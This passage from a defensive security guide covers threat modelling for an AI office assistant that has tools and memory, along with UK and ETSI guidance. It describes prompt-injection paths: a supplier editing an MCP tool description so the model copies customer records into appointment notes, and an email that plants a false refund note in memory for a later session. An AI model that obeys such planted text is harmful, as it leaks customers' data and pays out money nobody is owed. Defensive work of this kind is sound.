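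A widened permission is easy to overlook. Suppose the office assistant can't find a contract, so an administrator gives its service account access to every folder, including personnel files. The assistant has the same tools as before, but a prompt injection in an email can now expose salaries, and the threat model's estimate of the harm from a leak is too low.

An MCP tool's description can change without any action by the company. Suppose the developers replace their own calendar tool with another supplier's MCP server. The supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, could add a sentence to the tool's description telling the model to put the customer's full record in the notes of each appointment. The model would read the new text the next time the application fetched the tool list. A program that compares only tool names would not detect the change. The program should store each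 tool's approved description and input format and, if either changes, disable the tool until someone has read the new version.

Adding memory to an assistant changes the threat model, because an attack can start in one session and take effect in another. A customer's email on Monday could make the assistant save a false note that the customer is entitled to refunds without a receipt. When another employee opens the customer's case on Thursday, the assistant could act on that note. Deleting the email before Thursday wouldn't help, because the note would still be there. The team has to find out who can cause the assistant to save a note, whose sessions will load it, and how to delete it.

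Replacing the model doesn't change the grid, but it makes many of the test results obsolete. Even if the old model refused all 50 emails that tried to obtain a credit, the new one may not. Tests that called the credit tool directly are still good evidence if the tool's code hasn't changed. Providers can also update a model without changing its name. If the provider offers fixed versions, the company can use one and choose when to upgrade. Otherwise, it can run a small set of injection tests every week.

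Assumptions go out of date too. Teams often use them to exclude threats. For example, a team might write "only employees can edit the shared drive" and not consider outside attackers there. That exclusion may be reasonable until the purchasing department gives a supplier an account. A team should write down each assumption with the name of someone who would know if it stopped being true.

| Change | What to revisit in the threat model | Tests to rerun |
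|---|---|---|
| New connector | Entry points, outward actions, data paths and trust boundaries | Every new pair, and attacks that pass through the connector to an older tool |
| Widened permission | The tool table, the impact of a leak, and any risk accepted because access was narrower | Direct calls at the new limit; searches with a junior employee's account; injections that end in this tool |
| Changed MCP tool description | Who can edit the text, and which arguments the model now fills in | Attacks planted in the description; ordinary tasks, to see whether the model still picks the right tool |
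| New memory | Who can cause a note, who reads it and how long it lasts | Attacks planted in one session and triggered in another; deletion of notes |
| Replaced model | Assumptions about what the model refuses, and where the provider processes data | All injection tests, with some new wordings; ordinary tasks |
| New group with access to a source | The list of possible attackers and the assumptions about them | Attacks planted from an account like theirs |
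| Changed network settings | The addresses that the application can reach | Attempts to connect to forbidden addresses from the application's own server |

A team should run that last test even if nobody has changed the settings, because a system's actual access can differ from what the team intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test machines that had internet access because of a misconfiguration, although the company and its partner believed they had none.

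### The UK code and the European standard

Under the UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, developers and system operators "shall" analyse threats and manage the risks to their systems. Their threat modelling "should include regular reviews and updates" and address attacks specific to AI. The code is voluntary, as the National Law Review explains, and its provisions are required, recommended or optional. A business that chooses to comply must meet the required ones.

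Under another provision, an AI system's permissions on other systems should be no wider than its functions need, and someone should assess the risk they create. The office assistant's service account would fail on the first point because it can read every customer record. An administrator who gave it access to the personnel files would also need to have the risk of that access assessed.

More general UK government guidance on threat modelling advises repeating the work whenever a design change affects security or someone identifies a new threat that could compromise the service. Every change in the table above could meet one of these conditions.

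According to Deloitte, the UK government planned to update the code and its guidance to match the final standard from ETSI, a European standards body. A company that wants to claim compliance should therefore work from the current text of that standard, EN 304 223, rather than an old copy of the UK code.

### A minimal version for a small team

All this takes time that a small team may not have. The ten student teams spent an average of 25 person-hours on their analyses, about half of it writing up the threats they found. Scandariato and colleagues estimate that one analyst examining every element exhaustively would need up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram in the study and 26 for the largest. The later teams, who drew diagrams about three times as large, spent nearly 74 hours. At €60 an hour, 25 hours would cost the office assistant's company €1,500, the same as three fraudulent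 credits of €500. That is easy to justify for an assistant that can pay out money, but not for a chat page without tools, where half an hour may be enough.

A team that can spend only a few hours should start with the worst outcomes. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in industry, one considering risk from the start and the other leaving it until the end. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats and described the attacks in more detail. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The rate of finding high-priority threats did not differ between the techniques, so the extra time may partly explain the larger number. Considering risk from the start still makes sense for a small team, which can accept missing a few minor threats.

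A minimal version for the office assistant could fit on two pages:

1. Write down the three or four worst things the assistant could do, such as paying someone who isn't owed money or leaking the customer database.
2. Export the live list of tools and permissions. Add the places where outsiders can put text, and ask someone from another department what is missing.
3. For each of the worst outcomes, write out the easiest attack path step by step.
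4. Put at least one limit on each path that doesn't depend on the model, and test it directly.
5. Send an attack along each path by its real route, and record the date, the configuration and the result.
6. List the changes that would make the team look at the document again.

At the students' rate of one correct threat every 33 minutes, two people working for two hours would find about seven. That won't cover the assistant, but even a rough threat model can direct testing well. Jedrzejewski and colleagues cite researchers who successfully attacked an application built on ChatGPT by following an ad hoc threat model. The team could start from a language model's draft, as long as someone checks it against the live system.

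Under UK government guidance, threat modelling is a job for security specialists. A small company without one can write the first draft itself and pay a consultant for a few hours to look for gaps. Those hours will probably be more useful than the same number of extra hours from the original team, because the student teams that spent longer didn't find more.

The threat model will go out of date if updating it depends on someone remembering that it exists. Staff surveyed by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked for templates, a short training session, clear ownership and a connection to the tickets they already use to track work. For the office assistant, the ticket for any new connector could have two compulsory fields, one for who can write to the connector and one for what the assistant can do through it. A developer who can't fill in the first field has probably found an entry point that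 isn't in the threat model.
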